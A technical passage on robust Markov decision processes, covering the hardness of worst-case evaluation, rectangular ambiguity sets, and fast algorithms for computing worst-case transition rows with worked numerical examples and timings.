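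NP-hardness describes the hardest cases in a family, and a particular problem may be much easier. The manufacturer's ambiguity set has a single unknown number, and the four-vertex graph has only λ. If a set is a short list of models, the agent can evaluate them one by one. Kumar and colleagues argue that the integer-programming proof does not carry over to sets that contain all tables within a certain total distance of a nominal model, even though such sets link every state with every other. The proof needs many separate linear constraints, and a ball around one model has only one. They therefore call these sets potentially tractable. The lack of a hardness proof does not guarantee a fast algorithm, though, and their own method has to solve another maximisation problem at each step, which it does approximately.

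Every model in the set gives a return at least as high as the true worst case, so a search that stops before finding the worst model overstates what the policy guarantees. An agent that relies on that figure may do worse than it expects. One bad model is enough to show that a policy can do badly, and anyone can check it by solving the Bellman equation. Showing that a policy *cannot* do badly requires showing that no model in the set gives a low return, which in the graph example amounts to showing that no Hamiltonian cycle exists.

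The state-by-state calculation is conservative, sometimes so much that its answer is useless. If each clause of the formula has three different variables, it returns 0 for every formula, solvable or not. The adversary can set any single x_i to 0 or 1, leave the other variables at 1/2, and still satisfy all the inequalities. Because the calculation treats the two gates separately, it uses x_i = 0 at the first gate and x_i = 1 at the second.

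### The same formula on a different set

With a known transition model, finding the best policy is easy. With a known policy, finding the worst model is NP-hard. This is odd, because the policy and the model enter the calculation in almost the same way. The chance of moving from s to s' in one step is

Σ π(s,a) P(s,a,s'),

where the sum runs over actions, and the expected reward for the step is a similar sum of products. Either factor could be the unknown. Grand-Clément concludes that the difference must lie in the sets over which the two sides optimise. Stationary policies form a product set, but an ambiguity set need not, and in the graph example the column condition prevents it.

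Swapping the roles of agent and adversary confirms this explanation. Suppose the agent moves around the graph itself, and each edge it chooses always takes it to the intended vertex. Its policy is a table π(i,j) that takes the place of P(i,j), and visiting state 1 now gives a reward of −1. In the four-vertex graph, the best policy is to go to state 3 and stay there, and ordinary policy iteration finds it immediately. Now add a rule that, for each vertex, the agent's probabilities of moving into it from all the vertices must add up to 1. The agent then faces exactly the adversary's old problem, so finding its best policy is NP-hard even though the transition model is known. The manufacturer that could afford to advertise or to do research, but not both, faced a small version of this problem.

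### When only the rewards are in doubt

Linked uncertainty does not always make a problem hard. Suppose the agent knows the transition probabilities but not the rewards. For each state and action, let d(s,a) be the expected number of times that the agent takes action a in state s, with later occasions discounted. At γ = 0.9 these numbers always add up to 10. The return is

R = Σ d(s,a) r(s,a),

which is linear in the rewards. The numbers that a policy can achieve are exactly the non-negative ones that satisfy, for every state s,

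Σ d(s,a) = p₀(s) + γ Σ d(s',a') P(s',a',s).

The first sum runs over the actions in s, the second over all state-action pairs, and p₀(s) is the chance of starting in s. Visits to a state come from starting there or moving there. When P is known, these equations are linear in d, and the agent can recover a policy from d by dividing each d(s,a) by the total for its state.

If each reward has its own interval, the worst case is the bottom of every interval, as Goh and colleagues remark. More generally, the rewards may lie in any polyhedron, defined by inequalities Σ B_k(s,a) r(s,a) ≥ b_k that may tie different states together. For a given d, the adversary minimises a linear function over this polyhedron, which is a linear program. Its dual, a maximisation problem with the same optimal value, is to maximise Σ b_k y_k over non-negative numbers y_k that satisfy Σ B_k(s,a) y_k = d(s,a) for every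 state-action pair. Since the agent also maximises over d, the max-min problem becomes a single linear program over d and y, which can be solved in polynomial time. The rewards at different states do not need to vary independently.

The manufacturer can use this method. Suppose that it trusts its transition table, including the 0.8, but expects the prices of advertising and research to rise by an unknown amount, at most 1 in total. This links the two states, because it advertises only in state 1 and does research only in state 2. Write a and b for the discounted numbers of times that it buys advertising and research, starting from state 1. At the present prices its return works out as 15.49 + 0.67 (a + b). The adversary puts the whole price rise on whichever item the manufacturer buys more often, so the worst-case return is

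15.49 + 0.67 (a + b) − max(a, b).

| Policy | Return at present prices | Worst-case return |
|---|---|---|
| Spend nothing | 15.49 | 15.49 |
| Research only | 18.05 | 14.24 |
| Advertise only | 20.31 | 13.13 |
| Advertise and research | 22.20 | 14.18 |
| Always research, advertise with probability 0.45 | 19.66 | 16.55 |

The linear program finds the policy in the last row. The manufacturer then buys each item 3.10 times in discounted terms, so the price rise costs it 3.10 however the adversary divides it. Among policies without randomisation, the best is to spend nothing. (The calculation assumes that the manufacturer commits itself in advance. If it could read the new prices off its first bills and react, it might do better.)

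The same device almost works when the transitions are unknown and the policy is fixed. Let d(s) be the discounted number of visits to state s. The equations for d now contain products of two unknowns, d(s) and P(s,s'), but the adversary can treat each product as a single unknown q(s,s'), the discounted number of moves from s to s'. A condition on one row of the table remains linear after this change. For example, P(1,2) ≤ 0.3 becomes q(1,2) ≤ 0.3 d(1). So if every row has its own polyhedron, finding the worst model is a linear program. Pérez (2026), in *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics*, also uses linear programming to prove that evaluation takes polynomial time when each state-action pair has its own polytope. A condition that links the rows does not survive the change. The requirement that column 2 add up to 1 becomes

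q(1,2)/d(1) + q(2,2)/d(2) + q(3,2)/d(3) + … = 1,

with unknowns in the denominators, and the problem is no longer a linear program.

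## Separate ambiguity for each state and action

Both hardness proofs rely on conditions that link different rows of the transition table. Without such links, the adversary can pick the worst probabilities for each state-action pair separately, and the robust problem becomes almost as easy as the ordinary one.

A row of the table is the list of probabilities P(s,a,s') for one state s, one action a and all next states s'. An ambiguity set is state-action-rectangular if each state-action pair has its own set 𝒫(s,a) of plausible rows, and the ambiguity set consists of all tables that take one row from each of these sets. It is called rectangular because, when two numbers vary independently over their own intervals, the possible pairs fill a rectangle.

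Suppose the manufacturer believes that advertising leads to state 1 with a probability between 0.7 and 0.9, and research with a probability between 0.6 and 0.8. If any number in the first range can occur with any number in the second, the set is state-action-rectangular. If both probabilities depend on the same unknown, such as general demand, the set is not rectangular, even though each range is unchanged. Grand-Clément's two-action example is not rectangular either, because one action reaches the good state with probability p and the other with probability 1 − p.

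Independence is a natural assumption when each state-action pair has its own records. Ten periods of advertising provide data for estimating the advertising row but not the research row, so there is no reason to expect the errors in the two estimates to be correlated.

According to Grand-Clément, Satia and Lave's 1973 paper already used this kind of set and noted its similarity to the stochastic games that Lloyd Shapley had studied. Givan and colleagues used it in 1997 with an interval for each probability. Iyengar and, separately, Nilim and El Ghaoui worked out a fuller theory in 2005. *Distributionally Robust Learning* (2021) credits the term "rectangularity" to Iyengar and says the assumption also lets the row change each time the agent returns to the same state and takes the same action. The max-min objective instead keeps the same model at every step, but the two versions have the same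 answer for state-action-rectangular sets.

### A maximum of separate minima

Fix a list of values v. If the agent takes action a in state s and lands in s', it gets the reward on the way plus the discounted value of s'. Call this total z(s') = r(s,a,s') + γ v(s'). The worst-case score of the action is the lowest average total that any plausible row allows:

m(s,a) = min over p in 𝒫(s,a) of Σ p(s') z(s').

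Now let the agent mix its actions, taking action a with probability π(s,a). The robust Bellman operator scores the mix by the lowest value that any model gives to

Σ π(s,a) × (average total of action a under its row),

where the sum runs over the actions. Each term contains a different row. Since π(s,a) is never negative, no term can fall below π(s,a) m(s,a). The adversary can also bring every term down to this level at once, because any plausible row for one action can go with any plausible row for another. The score of the mix is therefore Σ π(s,a) m(s,a), an average of the worst-case scores of the separate actions.

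An average cannot exceed the largest of its numbers, so the best mix puts all its weight on an action with the highest worst-case score:

(Tv)(s) = max over a of min over p in 𝒫(s,a) of Σ p(s') [ r(s,a,s') + γ v(s') ].

The robust greedy step now consists of solving one small problem for each action and comparing the results, so the agent never needs to randomise.

It did need to in the two-action example, where the first action does worst at p = 0 and the second at p = 1. No single model is bad for both actions, so an even mix does better than either action alone. *Partial Policy Iteration for L1-Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2020) puts the difference in terms of what the adversary knows. With a state-action-rectangular set, it is as if the adversary saw the agent's action before choosing the row, and tossing a coin is pointless against an opponent who sees how it lands. (When the actions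 in a state share their ambiguity, the adversary sees only the mix, and randomising can pay.)

### Why it does not matter who chooses first

State-action-rectangular sets restore the convenient properties that the general problem lacks, because the adversary can prepare its reply without knowing the policy.

Let v* be the list of values that satisfies Tv* = v*. For every state and action, the adversary picks a row in 𝒫(s,a) that gives the lowest average total when the next states have values v*. Each set must be closed so that such a row exists. These rows form a table P̃, which belongs to the ambiguity set because the set contains every combination of plausible rows.

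If P̃ is the true model and the agent knows it, the values v* satisfy the ordinary Bellman optimality equation,

v*(s) = max over a of Σ P̃(s,a,s') [ r(s,a,s') + γ v*(s') ].

No policy of any kind can return more than v* under P̃, by the usual argument for a known model. Since P̃ is one of the plausible models, no policy can guarantee more than v*. The policy that takes the highest-scoring action in each state returns at least v* under every model in the set, by the argument that made v* a lower bound for general sets. That policy therefore has the best possible worst-case return. It is stationary and deterministic, and it is best from every starting state.

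When ambiguity is separate for each state and action, seeing the model before choosing a policy does not raise the return the agent can guarantee. The adversary can commit to P̃ first, and the agent still gets no more than v*, so max over π of min over P of R(π,P) equals min over P of max over π of R(π,P). In the manufacturer example with one doubtful probability, an adversary that commits to 0.7 for advertising holds the return from state 1 to 18.05, which is also what the best robust policy guarantees. For some other ambiguity sets, seeing the model first does help. In the two-action example, if p can only be 0 or 1, an agent that sees the model first earns 4.74, while no policy chosen in advance guarantees more than 4.29.

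The usual theorems for exchanging a maximum and a minimum require convex sets. This proof never averages two models, so it also covers non-convex sets, such as one that lists only three scenarios for each row. Grand-Clément stresses how unusual this is, since without independent actions a non-convex set can make memory valuable, as it did for the agent that faced only p = 0 and p = 1. If each of that agent's two actions instead has its own unknown, and either always reaches the good state or never does, there are four models, including one where neither action ever works. Every policy earns 0 in that model, so learning cannot help.

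The proof also shows that an adversary gains nothing from being able to change the transition rows over time. The lower bound is proved one step at a time, so it still holds if the rows change at every visit, and the fixed table P̃ already limits the agent to v*.

The table P̃ is a worst case for v*, but it need not be the worst model for every policy. Suppose an action leads to state X or state Y with unknown probabilities. The worst row sends the agent to the state where the policy behaves badly, so it can differ between policies.

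### Moving probability from the best state to the worst

The remaining problem is to find the worst row for one state and one action. If 𝒫(s,a) is a polytope, this is a linear program that any general solver can handle. But each robust greedy step requires solving one for every state-action pair. With 200 states and 200 actions, that means 40,000 linear programs, and the time for each can grow with the cube of the number of states (Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, 2018, *Fast Bellman Updates for Robust MDPs*). Much faster methods exist for the most common ambiguity sets.

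An L1 ball contains all rows whose distance from the nominal row is at most some radius, where the distance is the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities. Suppose an action can lead to three states with totals z of 10, 5 and 0, and the nominal probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The ordinary score is

0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.2 × 0 = 6.5.

Let the radius be 0.4. Taking probability from one state and giving it to another counts twice in the distance, once for the loss and once for the gain, so the adversary can move 0.2. The most harmful move is from the best state to the worst. The row becomes 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, and the score falls to

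0.3 × 10 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.4 × 0 = 4.5.

If a second action leads with certainty to an outcome worth 5, the ordinary greedy step chooses the first action because 6.5 is greater than 5, while the robust greedy step chooses the second because 5 is greater than the first action's worst-case value of 4.5.

The general method follows the same steps:

1. Find the next state with the lowest total. It receives all the probability that moves.
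2. Sort the other states by their totals, from highest to lowest.
3. Take probability from the highest state until it has none left, then from the next one, and so on, until half the radius has moved or the lowest state holds everything.

This is optimal because every unit of probability costs the adversary the same amount of distance wherever it comes from and wherever it goes. The adversary should therefore spend its budget on the largest drops first. As the radius grows, the first action's row and score change as follows:

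| Radius | Worst row for totals 10, 5, 0 | Worst-case score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 6.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 5.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | 4.5 |
| 1.0 | 0, 0.3, 0.7 | 1.5 |
| 1.6 | 0, 0, 1 | 0 |

The score drops by 5 for each unit of radius until the best state has no probability left. After that, probability can come only from the middle state, and the score drops half as fast. The score falls below 5, the value of the certain outcome, once the radius exceeds 0.3.

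Sorting is the slowest part, so one row takes time proportional to S log S for S states. If rewards do not depend on the next state, the totals have the same order for every row, and one sort is enough for the whole greedy step.

The robust greedy step switched to the second action because its outcome was certain. If its row had also had a radius of 0.4, the adversary could have moved 0.2 of the probability from the outcome worth 5 to the one worth 0. The second action would then have scored 4, and the agent would have kept the first. A worst case that lowers the value of all actions about equally reduces the guaranteed return but may not change which action the agent chooses.

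The radius can come from data. Ho and colleagues mention a 2003 bound by Weissman and colleagues. After n observations of an action with S possible next states, the true row lies further than ρ from the observed frequencies with probability at most (2^S − 2) e^(−nρ²/2). With three next states and a radius of 0.4, about 60 observations bring this probability to 5%. A problem with 20 states and five actions has 100 rows, and all of them have to lie in their sets at once. To keep the radius at 0.4 with 95% confidence overall, the agent would need about 270 observations of every state-action pair.

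A plain L1 ball treats all next states alike, even if the modeller knows some probabilities much better than others. A weighted ball multiplies each state's change in probability by a weight, so that changing a well-known probability uses up more of the budget. With weights, the simple rule no longer works. Ho and colleagues give an example with totals 2.9, 0.9, 1.5 and 0, nominal probabilities 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, and weights 1, 1, 2 and 2. The adversary first moves probability from the first state to the second, although the fourth is worse, because moving it to the fourth uses 3 units of budget per unit of probability instead of 2 and does less damage per unit of budget. With a larger budget, the adversary moves the same probability on from the second state to the fourth, so a state can gain probability and then lose it as the budget grows.

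Their method starts with a radius of zero, where the worst row is the nominal one, and follows the worst row as the radius grows. Only two probabilities change at a time, one falling and one rising. The method therefore only has to find the order of these pairs, and the score is piecewise linear in the radius, as in the table above. For weighted balls, the running time can grow with the square of the number of states, but discarding states that can never receive probability usually avoids this.

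### Intervals

An interval set gives every probability in a row its own lower and upper limit. The adversary's method is to fill the row from the bottom:

1. Set every probability to its lower limit.
2. Give the probability that is still missing to the state with the lowest total, up to its upper limit.
3. Continue with the next lowest state until the row adds up to 1.

With a margin of 0.2 on each side of every entry in the same nominal row, the lower limits are 0.3, 0.1 and 0, which leaves 0.6 of the probability to assign. The worst state gets 0.4, which brings it to its upper limit, and the middle state gets the remaining 0.2. The result is again 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, with a score of 4.5. With a margin of 0.1, the score is 5.5. The running time is again proportional to S log S because the states must be sorted.

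The two kinds of set agree here because there are only three next states. An L1 ball limits the total change across a row, whereas an interval set limits each entry separately, so many small changes can add up. With 20 equally likely next states and a margin of 0.01 on each, the adversary can lower ten probabilities and raise the other ten, moving 0.1 of probability in total. An L1 ball would need a radius of 0.2 to allow this.

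For a row with only two next states, the worst case is one end of the interval. Suppose the manufacturer now doubts its whole table and allows a margin of 0.1 on each of the four rows. State 1 is the better state under every policy, so the adversary lowers every chance of reaching it by 0.1. The best robust policy is still to advertise and do research, as with the original estimates, but it guarantees only 13.30 from state 1 instead of 22.20. Spending nothing guarantees 6.59. The best robust policy dropped advertising when only advertising was in doubt, but it keeps advertising here because equal doubt about all four rows preserves advertising's advantage of 0.3 in the chance of reaching state 1.

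### Kullback-Leibler balls

The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far a row p is from the nominal row q by

D(p,q) = Σ p(s') log( p(s') / q(s') ).

The Kullback-Leibler divergence D(p,q) is zero when the rows p and q are equal and grows as they separate. A Kullback-Leibler ball contains all rows with D(p,q) at most κ. Its boundary is curved, so the worst row is not the solution of a linear program, and there is no simple order in which to move probability. Finding the worst row still reduces to a search over one number.

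Take any positive number λ and charge the adversary λ for each unit of divergence beyond κ, with a refund for each unit it leaves unused. For a row inside the ball, the charge is zero or negative, so the average total plus the charge is at most the average total itself. The lowest value of this sum over all rows, inside or outside the ball, is therefore at most the worst-case score. Calculus gives the row that attains it, in which each probability is proportional to

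q(s') e^(−z(s')/λ),

so that states with high totals lose probability and states with low totals gain it, all by a smooth rule. Substituting this row into the sum gives

−λ log Σ q(s') e^(−z(s')/λ) − λκ.

Every λ gives a lower bound on the worst-case score. Because the ball is convex, the largest of these bounds equals the score. The agent can find the best λ by bisection, which repeatedly halves an interval that contains it. Testing each value takes time proportional to S, and each extra digit of accuracy takes three or four more halvings.

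For the row 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 with totals 10, 5 and 0, the KL ball with κ = 0.08 lies inside the L1 ball of radius 0.4, by Pinsker's inequality. The best λ is about 10.2, the worst row is roughly 0.33, 0.32 and 0.35, and the score is 4.89. This is less cautious than the 4.5 from the L1 ball, but the robust greedy step still chooses the certain 5.

| Set around the nominal row | Time to find one worst row with S states | Score in the example |
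|---|---|---|
| Nominal row only | S | 6.5 |
| L1 ball, radius 0.4 | S log S | 4.5 |
| Intervals, margin 0.2 | S log S | 4.5 |
| Kullback-Leibler ball, κ = 0.08 | S times the number of halvings | 4.89 |

Kullback-Leibler and L1 balls also treat unseen events differently. If the nominal probability of a next state is zero, it is zero in every row of a Kullback-Leibler ball, so the ambiguity set omits any disaster that never occurred in the records. An L1 ball can be too broad, because the adversary may move probability to the worst state in the whole problem, even if no action could ever lead there, unless the modeller rules that transition out.

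Modellers can also use the sets that Nilim and El Ghaoui proposed. Russel's list of these includes regions of rows that make the observed data likely and a version that also uses prior information. Nilim and El Ghaoui argued that solving the robust problem with their sets takes asymptotically the same amount of computation as solving the ordinary one.

### Measured times

Ho and colleagues timed their method for finding a single worst row against Gurobi 7.5, a commercial solver for linear programs, on random problems and on inventory problems with 50 to 400 states. Their method was about 1,000 times as fast for plain L1 balls and about 100 times as fast for weighted balls. The advantage did not grow much with the number of states.

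Times for a complete update give a better idea of the practical cost. In slides for *Fast Bellman Updates for Robust MDPs*, Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann report these figures for a stock-keeping problem with 200 states and 200 actions:

| Method | Plain L1 ball | Weighted L1 ball |
|---|---|---|
| General solver (Gurobi) | 1.1 minutes | 1.2 minutes |
| Specialised method | 0.6 seconds | 0.8 seconds |

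An ordinary update, with known probabilities, took 0.04 seconds. For plain balls, the specialised method is thus about 15 times as slow as an ordinary update and about 110 times as fast as the general solver, a smaller factor than for single rows. At γ = 0.9, an agent needs about 88 rounds of updates for four digits of accuracy, which would take an hour and a half with the general solver and less than a minute with the specialised method. According to the slides, Iyengar, and Strehl and colleagues, had earlier developed methods for plain L1 balls that are equally fast in principle. The advance in 2018 was to cover weighted balls and sets in which the actions share a budget.

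Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2026), in *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets*, go further with the shared-budget case, but the core of their method is again a problem about one row. It reverses the question. Instead of fixing the radius and asking how low the score can go, it fixes a score β and asks for the smallest distance from the nominal row at which the adversary can reach it. For the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the answer is the largest value over α ≥ 0 of

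−βα − log Σ q(s') e^(−α z(s')),

which bisection again finds quickly. In the example with totals 10, 5 and 0, the smallest divergence that pulls the score down to 5 is 0.070. The reversed question thus tells the agent directly how much doubt it takes to change its decision: any ball with κ above 0.070 makes the certain outcome the better choice.

On artificial problems with 10 to 100 states, Ho and colleagues' method solved this reversed problem for L1 distances 240 to 1,500 times as fast as three commercial solvers, depending on the solver and the problem size. For the Kullback-Leibler divergence, it was 100 to 200 times as fast as MOSEK, the only one of the three that handles logarithms directly.

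The new method is faster in theory but was not always faster in practice. In complete runs with L1 sets whose actions share a budget, it solved the largest artificial problem, with 100 states and 100 actions, in 104 seconds. The older specialised method took 4,241 seconds and Gurobi about nine hours. On all 15 standard benchmark problems, however, the older method was faster, for example taking 31 seconds instead of 560 on a simulated taxi task.

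## Separate ambiguity for each state, shared across its actions

When every action has its own ambiguity set, the adversary can choose the worst transition probabilities for all of them at once. The manufacturer that allowed a margin of 0.1 on each of its four rows was guarding, in state 1, against an error of 0.1 in the row for advertising and another 0.1 in the row for not advertising. It might well believe that the errors in those two rows total only about 0.1. A wider class of ambiguity sets can represent that belief, and the agent can still solve the problem state by state.

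An ambiguity set is state-rectangular if each state s has its own set 𝒫(s) of plausible transition tables, with one row per action, and the ambiguity set contains every model formed by choosing one table for each state. The choice of table in one state therefore places no restriction on the choice in another, although the rows for different actions in the same state may depend on each other. Every state-action-rectangular set is also state-rectangular, as is the set in the two-action example, where one unknown p governs both actions at the start and nothing else. The example with states A and B is not state-rectangular because the same p appears in both states. Ho and colleagues trace the idea to Le Tallec's 2007 doctoral thesis at MIT and to the 2013 paper by Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem.

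Randomising can help again, because the adversary now sees only the probabilities the agent gives its actions, not the action it draws. Suppose that in each state the manufacturer's estimated chances of reaching state 1 may be too high by at most 0.1, summed over the two actions. If the manufacturer always advertises and always does research, the adversary puts the whole error on those two actions, and the policy guarantees 13.30 from state 1, no more than before. If the manufacturer tosses a fair coin between its two actions at every step, only half of any error takes effect, however the adversary divides it. That policy guarantees 14.40, the most that any policy can. If the original estimates are right, however, tossing a coin earns 18.85, compared with 22.20 for always advertising and doing research.

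### A small game in every state

For a fixed list of values v, the robust greedy step amounts to solving one zero-sum game per state. In state s, the agent picks a mix of actions to maximize the score in the robust Bellman operator, and the adversary picks a table from 𝒫(s) to minimize it. The score is a sum of terms that each multiply one probability from the mix by one from the table, so it is linear in either the mix or the table when the other is fixed.

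This linearity lets us apply Sion's minimax theorem, a generalisation of von Neumann's. Under this theorem, it does not matter who moves first if both players choose from closed, bounded, convex sets and the function is continuous, concave in the maximiser's choice and convex in the minimiser's. Linear functions are both concave and convex, and the possible mixes of actions form a convex set, so the theorem applies at each state where 𝒫(s) is closed and convex.

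To see why an agent would mix actions, suppose a state has a single unknown p. Each action's score is then a straight line in p. An adversary that moves first picks the p that makes the highest line as low as possible. Often a rising line and a falling line cross there. An agent that moves first can then mix those two actions so that their slopes cancel, which makes its score equal to the height of the crossing for every p.

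With more unknowns the agent may have to mix more actions, but Grand-Clément proves that it never needs more than the dimension of 𝒫(s) plus one. A doctor choosing among 50 treatments whose effects all depend on one unknown number needs to randomize between at most two of them. Even that may be hard to defend to patients and staff, since it leaves part of the decision to chance.

### A best policy with an irrational probability

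In another of Grand-Clément's examples, an agent at a start state has two actions, and after either one it moves to a final state or stays where it is. It leaves with probability p under the first action and 1 − p under the second, where p can be anything from 0 to 1. Leaving is worth 1 after the first action and 2 after the second, including all later rewards. Staying earns no immediate reward, and γ is 1/2.

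An agent that always takes the same action guarantees 0, because the adversary can keep it at the start for ever. If it takes the first action with probability x at every step, its return is

2 × [ xp + 2(1 − x)(1 − p) ] / [ 1 + xp + (1 − x)(1 − p) ].

For fixed x this expression either rises or falls throughout as p grows, so the worst case is at one end. At p = 0 the return is 4(1 − x)/(2 − x), which falls as x grows, and at p = 1 it is 2x/(1 + x), which rises. The best x makes the two equal, which gives

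x² + 2x − 2 = 0,

so x = √3 − 1, or about 0.73. The guaranteed return is about 0.85.

The one-step game shows where the square root comes from. Staying is worth half the value of the start state, or 0.42, so the scores are:

| | p = 0 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First action | 0.42 | 1 |
| Second action | 2 | 0.42 |

Linear equations are enough to solve a game like this when its numbers are fixed. But the 0.42 is half the value of the game, so solving for that value requires a quadratic equation.

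The best stationary policy has irrational probabilities even though every number in the problem's description is rational. With a known transition model, rational data would guarantee a rational best policy, because a linear program finds a best policy and a solvable linear program with rational data always has a rational solution. Grand-Clément compares the situation to Nash equilibria in games with more than two players, and leaves it as an exercise to show that other robust problems require solving polynomial equations of any degree. Rounding loses little in practice, since an agent that rounds x to 0.73 guarantees 0.844 instead of 0.845.

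### Why a stationary policy is enough

For state-rectangular sets whose tables 𝒫(s) form closed convex sets, three things hold together. The agent can guarantee as much by choosing first as the adversary would allow it by choosing first:

max over π of min over P of R(π,P) = min over P of max over π of R(π,P).

Some stationary policy attains this value even when history-dependent policies compete, and that policy is best from every starting state.

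Sion's theorem cannot be applied directly to R, because R need not be convex, or even quasi-convex, in the transition probabilities. Suppose a chain collects a single reward only if it passes a gate in one state, with probability a, and then a gate in another state, with probability b, where a and b can vary independently. The return is proportional to ab, so it is 0 at a = 1, b = 0 and at a = 0, b = 1, but positive at the midpoint, a = b = 1/2. A quasi-convex function cannot be higher at the midpoint than at both ends. The proof instead applies the theorem to one step at a time, where the score is linear, and then combines the states.

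Let v* be the list of values with Tv* = v*, which exists for any ambiguity set. In each state s, play the one-step game with the next states worth v*. Its value is v*(s), by the definition of T. Sion's theorem then provides a mix π*(s) and a table P*(s) such that

- against P*(s), no mix scores more than v*(s);
- against π*(s), no table in 𝒫(s) brings the score below v*(s).

The mixes π*(s) form a stationary policy π*, because an agent may choose its mix in each state freely. The tables P*(s) form a transition model P*, which belongs to the ambiguity set because the set is state-rectangular. If the states were linked, the worst tables for different states might not form a model in the set, as happened with states A and B.

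By the second property, π* attains the scores in Tv*, so by the earlier argument for general sets it earns at least v* from every state, whichever model is true.

Under P*, no policy earns more than v*, even one with memory. The two properties together imply that v* solves the ordinary Bellman optimality equation for P*. So the agent can guarantee v*, and an adversary that commits to P* in advance can keep it from earning more. Neither side gains by moving second. Both bounds hold from every starting state, and therefore for any distribution over starting states.

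The proof in the state-action-rectangular case had the same two halves, but it needed no minimax theorem to build the adversary's model, because the worst row for an action did not depend on how often the agent took it. Grand-Clément proves this theorem in two ways. The first rewrites the return as the smallest starting value among all lists v that are at least their own one-step scores, then applies Sion's theorem inside each state's constraint. The second uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, as in the classic proof that finite games have Nash equilibria, to find a policy and a model that are best replies to each other.

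A best reply to the adversary's model P* need not be a good robust policy, and a worst case for the optimal mix need not be P*. In the example with √3, P* has p = √3 − 1, where both actions are worth exactly 0.85. Every policy is therefore a best reply to P*, including the one that always takes the first action and guarantees only 0. The optimal mix, x = √3 − 1, earns the same under every p, so every p is a worst case for it, including p = 0, where an agent that knew the model would earn 2. Ordinary planning against P* finds the right value but can return a terrible policy, so the agent has to solve the game for its own mix.

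### What goes wrong without convexity

Suppose that only p = 0 and p = 1 are plausible in the same example. The robust greedy step is unchanged, because a linear function has the same minimum over a set as over all averages of the set's members. The half of the proof that gives the agent its guarantee also still holds. So π* is still the best stationary policy from every starting state, as Grand-Clément shows for state-rectangular sets in general. Finding it is no harder than in the convex case.

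The half that limits the agent fails, since the model with p = 0.73 is no longer in the set. As in the earlier two-model example, memory now pays: an agent can take the first action once and, if it is still at the start, the second action from then on. If p is 1 it leaves at once with 1. If p is 0 it leaves one step later with 2, which discounting halves. It gets 1 either way, compared with 0.85 for the best stationary policy. (No policy can guarantee more, because 1 is the highest possible return when p is 1.)

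A modeller with a short list of scenarios can add all their averages to the set, which makes a stationary policy optimal. But the policy then also protects against models that nobody considered plausible, and here the guarantee falls from 1 to 0.85. For state-action-rectangular sets, adding the averages never lowers the guarantee.

### Sharing a budget between actions

The theorem makes the robust greedy step well behaved, but the agent still has to compute it. If 𝒫(s) is a polytope, the step is a linear program, and for other convex sets general methods for saddle points apply. Faster algorithms exist for the most common kind of state-rectangular set, in which the actions of a state share one budget:

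Σ over a of d(p_a, q_a) ≤ κ,

where q_a is the nominal row of action a, p_a is the row the adversary picks, and d is a measure of distance.

By Sion's theorem, the adversary can move first without changing the value. The agent then replies with a single best action, so the adversary must push down the scores of all the actions. The value of the state is the lowest number θ such that the adversary can bring every action's score to θ or below within its budget κ. Finding the minimum budget this takes for each action is the reversed one-row problem from the previous section. The adversary can reach θ if these minimum budgets sum to at most κ, and bisection finds the lowest such θ.

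The first action from the earlier example has totals 10, 5 and 0 with nominal probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Its nominal score is 6.5, which falls by 5 for each unit of L1 distance. The second action nominally leads with certainty to the outcome worth 5, and its score falls by 2.5 per unit if the adversary may divert it to the outcome worth 0. Suppose the two actions share a budget of 0.4.

| Target θ | Cost for the first action | Cost for the second action | Total | Within 0.4? |
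|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 | yes |
| 4.5 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | no |
| 4.75 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.45 | no |
| 4.875 | 0.325 | 0.05 | 0.375 | yes |

The search closes in on 4.83, where the adversary spends 0.33 on the first action and 0.07 on the second.

A unit of budget lowers the first action's score twice as much as the second's, so the agent takes the second action twice as often, with probability 2/3. Each unit of budget then lowers the agent's score by 1.67 wherever the adversary uses it, and the agent is guaranteed 5.5 − 0.4 × 1.67 = 4.83. If the agent took only one action, the adversary could use the whole budget against it, which would guarantee only 4.5 for the first action or 4 for the second. The best mix favors the second action because it is harder to damage, even though its score is lower than the first's both nominally and in the worst case.

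A shared budget can be more or less cautious than separate ones, depending on its size. Separate radii of 0.4 give the state a value of 4.5. A shared budget of 0.6 gives the same value, and a smaller one, such as 0.4, gives a higher value. To cover an error of 0.4 in both rows at once, however, the shared budget has to be 0.8. The adversary may then use all of it on one action, which lowers the value to 4.17. Sharing therefore helps when the errors in different rows are unlikely to be large together, which the modeller has to judge from the data. Ho and colleagues expect state-rectangular sets to give better policies in typical cases, for instance when the set comes from an estimate.

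### Fast methods and their running times

If values lie between 0 and 100, bisection finds a state's value to within a millionth in about 27 trials. Each trial requires solving one single-row problem per action, so nearly all of the computation goes into solving these problems.

For L1 distances, *Partial Policy Iteration for L1-Robust Markov Decision Processes* runs the homotopy method once per action, tracking the worst row as the budget grows. This gives a piecewise linear curve of the action's score against the budget, which the algorithm inverts to find the budget needed to bring the score down to any θ. The sum of the inverted curves is also piecewise linear, so the algorithm can search among its corners and needs no error tolerance. However, with unequal weights on the next states, one action's curve can have as many as S² pieces for S states.

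Ho and colleagues avoid tracing the curve. They solve the one-row problem for the given θ through its dual, which has far fewer unknowns. How they finish depends on the distance:

- For weighted L1 distances, the dual has a single unknown, and its objective is a line with at most 2S − 3 corners. The algorithm sorts the corners and walks along them until the line stops rising.
- For weighted squared distances (the L2 case), two equations in two unknowns determine the answer. One of the equations does not involve θ, so the algorithm traces its solutions once, as a path of at most 2S straight pieces, and reuses the path at every trial.
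- For the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the single unknown is the number α from the previous section, and a second bisection finds it.
- The Burg entropy is the same divergence with the nominal row and the adversary's row exchanged. Its unknown lies between 0 and 1, and bisection works again.

The bisection methods solve the small problem only approximately. The errors in the costs of the A actions add up, so each cost must be computed more precisely as the number of actions grows, which adds a factor of log A to the running time.

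The next table gives the growth rates, leaving out factors that depend only on the required accuracy. It also gives the times for completely solving artificial problems with 100 states and 10 actions at γ = 0.99.

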